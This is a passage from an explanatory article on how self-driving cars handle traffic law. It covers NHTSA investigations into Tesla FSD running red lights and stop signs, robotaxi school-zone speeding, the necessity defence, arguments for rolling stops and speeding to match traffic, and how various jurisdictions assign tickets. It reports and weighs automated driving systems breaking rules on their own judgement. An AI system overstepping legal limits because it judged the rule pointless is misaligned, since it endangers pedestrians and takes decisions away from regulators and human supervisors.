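Most of these look like errors, unlike the rolling stop. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red, which few attentive drivers do. Some owners reported that the car's display showed the wrong signal. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so something about that place probably caused the errors. Tesla has since taken action there.

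With FSD, unlike in a driverless car, the person behind the wheel remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver enough time to intervene. A car that pulls away from a red light at 2 m/s² covers 4 m in two seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will have only just touched the brake by then, and the car may already be past the line.

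By December the count had reached 80 reports. Part of the increase may be due to publicity, since news of an investigation prompts owners to complain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) adds violations at railway crossings to the definition of the alleged defect. For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asks how many miles customers drove with FSD engaged, which is needed to calculate a rate from the 80 reports.

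Tesla repeatedly asked for more time. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that staff still had to check 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek (2026) reported a further extension to 9 March for crash data. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines, three months after the original deadline. The case was still a preliminary evaluation in March, when NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into FSD in poor visibility. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations.

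One fatal crash shows how little the public may learn from such records. In Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 drove through a stop sign in July 2025 and struck a Honda, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to the redacted federal data and found that Tesla had reported the driver-assistance system's status as "Verified Engaged". That status covers any use within 30 seconds of the impact. It doesn't establish whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, or whether the driver had overridden it.

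### Violations with nobody at the wheel

A robotaxi has no driver who can correct the software. Days after Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, NHTSA asked the company about online videos that appeared to show one car in the wrong lane and another speeding, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes the evidence as three social media videos and four incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a full investigation. The evidence is limited, but the robotaxis share software, so a confirmed fault in how it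 reads school-zone limits could affect every car.

NHTSA and later the NTSB opened investigations after Waymo cars failed to slow fully or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The failures followed Waymo's move towards "confidently assertive" driving, but that timing isn't evidence that the new style caused them. Assertive driving can be lawful, as when a car sets off promptly at a four-way stop, and passing a stopped school bus may instead come from misreading the scene. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that gives the software the relevant law directly. As the car approaches a bus with flashing lights, the system looks up the local rule and has a large language model advise the planner to stop.

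### When safety justifies breaking a rule

Hardly anyone argues that a self-driving car should obey a lane marking if that means hitting a child. D'Amato and colleagues argue that American law already covers such cases through the defence of necessity, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but shows that doing so prevented a greater harm. Florida's jury instructions, for example, require a real and imminent danger of significant harm that the defendant didn't intentionally cause. The defendant must also have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

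From this, D'Amato and colleagues derive an order of priority. The car must first keep its duty of care to every road user, then avoid collisions, and then obey the traffic code. It may break a specific rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful action would avoid it, following the rule would do more harm than breaking it, and the violation doesn't breach the duty owed to somebody else. A car may therefore swerve over a solid line to miss a pedestrian if the other lane is clear. It may not swerve into a cyclist to save the pedestrian, even if the cyclist would probably be hurt less. They warn that a court could treat the swerve as negligence if the car can't see whether the lane is clear.

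Courts have sometimes treated the exceptions as part of the rule. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals wrote that leaving a lane isn't an offence if it is prudent to deviate somewhat to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. But D'Amato and colleagues also cite a Florida court that held a driver to the exact wording of a rule against parking more than 12 inches from the kerb.

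A self-driving car usually needs no necessity defence to pass a double-parked van. Where the code lets drivers cross into the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let the car treat the van as an obstruction and pass when that is reasonably safe. Whether passing is safe depends on other drivers' violations. If the manoeuvre takes 6 seconds over 30 m and the limit allows an oncoming car to do 13 m/s, the self-driving car needs 108 m of clear road. If the oncoming driver is going 20 percent over the limit, it needs 124 m.

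A rolling stop at an empty intersection has no defence under the same test, because nobody is in danger and the car could reasonably stop. Speeding to keep up with traffic has no defence either, except perhaps in an emergency.

### Keeping up with traffic

The practical case for more flexibility is that a car that obeys every rule can obstruct other drivers. In 2015, the supplier Delphi drove a prototype from San Francisco to New York without exceeding a speed limit, and other drivers responded with obscene gestures, according to IEEE Spectrum. In the same article, Alain Kornhauser, a transport researcher at Princeton University, said that speed limits come with a "wink" because everybody knows a 55 mph limit means 64.

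A slower car also has more encounters with other drivers. If it keeps to 55 mph beside a lane moving at 64, it falls 9 miles behind that lane every hour. With 20 cars per mile in that lane, 180 cars pass it each hour, and each could cut in too closely. At 62 mph, 40 would pass it.

Evidence from human drivers only partly supports matching their speed. David Solomon's 1964 study of rural American highways found the lowest crash rates near the average traffic speed and higher rates for both slower and faster drivers. But some of the slow vehicles had been slowing to turn, which is itself dangerous, and many of the speeds were estimated after the crash. In 1997, Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes on 60 km/h city streets and compared them with the speeds of other cars passing the same places. They found that the risk roughly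 doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit, with no clear increase for slower drivers.

Speeding lengthens a self-driving car's stopping distance too. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 23 m to stop from 35 mph. If it were doing 40 mph to keep up with traffic, it would still be going about 21 mph after 23 m. The case for matching speed is therefore strongest on motorways, where cars rarely meet pedestrians and lane changes cause many of the conflicts. It is weak on city streets, where the car can usually move to the right lane or let others pass. Neither study measured self-driving cars, so the size of the effect for them is uncertain.

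### Full stops

Kornhauser made a similar argument about stop signs. He said that a full stop gives human drivers time to look both ways, while a car with cameras, lidar and radar on all sides can detect within a twentieth of a second whether something is coming.

Rolling through a stop sign saves little time. For a car that brakes at 2 m/s² and pulls away at 1.5 m/s², rolling through at 2.5 m/s instead of stopping saves about 1.5 seconds, plus any time the car would have stood still. The risk is mainly to people the sensors miss. Tesla's conditions required that the software detect no pedestrians, but it may not detect a child behind a parked car. At 2.5 m/s, a car with a half-second response needs 1.6 m to stop when braking hard, so it can still hit someone who steps out directly in front of it. An adult would probably escape serious injury, but a small child or a frail person might not.

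Pedestrians also use a stop as evidence that a car has yielded. Someone at a crosswalk can't check whether a driverless car has detected her, and there may be no driver to make eye contact with. A blind pedestrian may listen for the car to stop. If the car keeps rolling whenever its software classifies the way as clear, these pedestrians have to guess whether it has detected them.

A full stop can surprise a driver behind who expects the car to roll, but gentler braking reduces that risk without breaking the rule.

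D'Amato and colleagues argue that if self-driving cars reliably obey traffic law, legislators can change how a whole fleet drives by changing the law, which they can't do with human drivers. On this view, a company that thinks a rule does nothing for safety should take it up with regulators rather than decide for itself. Kornhauser also wanted the law changed, so the disagreement is mostly about what a company may do before that happens. Unwritten tolerance works poorly for a fleet because of the scale. A police officer can let one driver off for rolling through an empty intersection, but 1,000 robotaxis that each pass 50 stop signs a day would make the same choice 50,000 times a day.

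### Who gets the ticket

Traffic enforcement usually relies on ticketing the driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite. Assembly Bill 1777, a California law passed in 2024, lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from 1 July 2026. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless fleets and can restrict or suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023. Those sanctions are far heavier than a fine, so the notices may matter most as a record of repeated violations.

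A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, so police can cite the owner. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes an authorised company answerable to the regulator.

German law is the most specific about what the car must do. Under a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, a driverless car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a safe state and propose possible manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who can approve one. If no exception in the code already allows the car to cross the line to pass the double-parked van, the supervisor would decide whether it may. This keeps someone accountable for each violation, but the car blocks the street until the supervisor answers.

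NHTSA can't write traffic tickets, and it "does not pre-approve new technologies or vehicle systems", as it noted after the Austin videos. Once cars are on the road, it treats unlawful driving as a possible safety defect. A recall is slower than a ticket, but it can change the behaviour of every car with the same software, as Tesla's recall did by removing the rolling stop.
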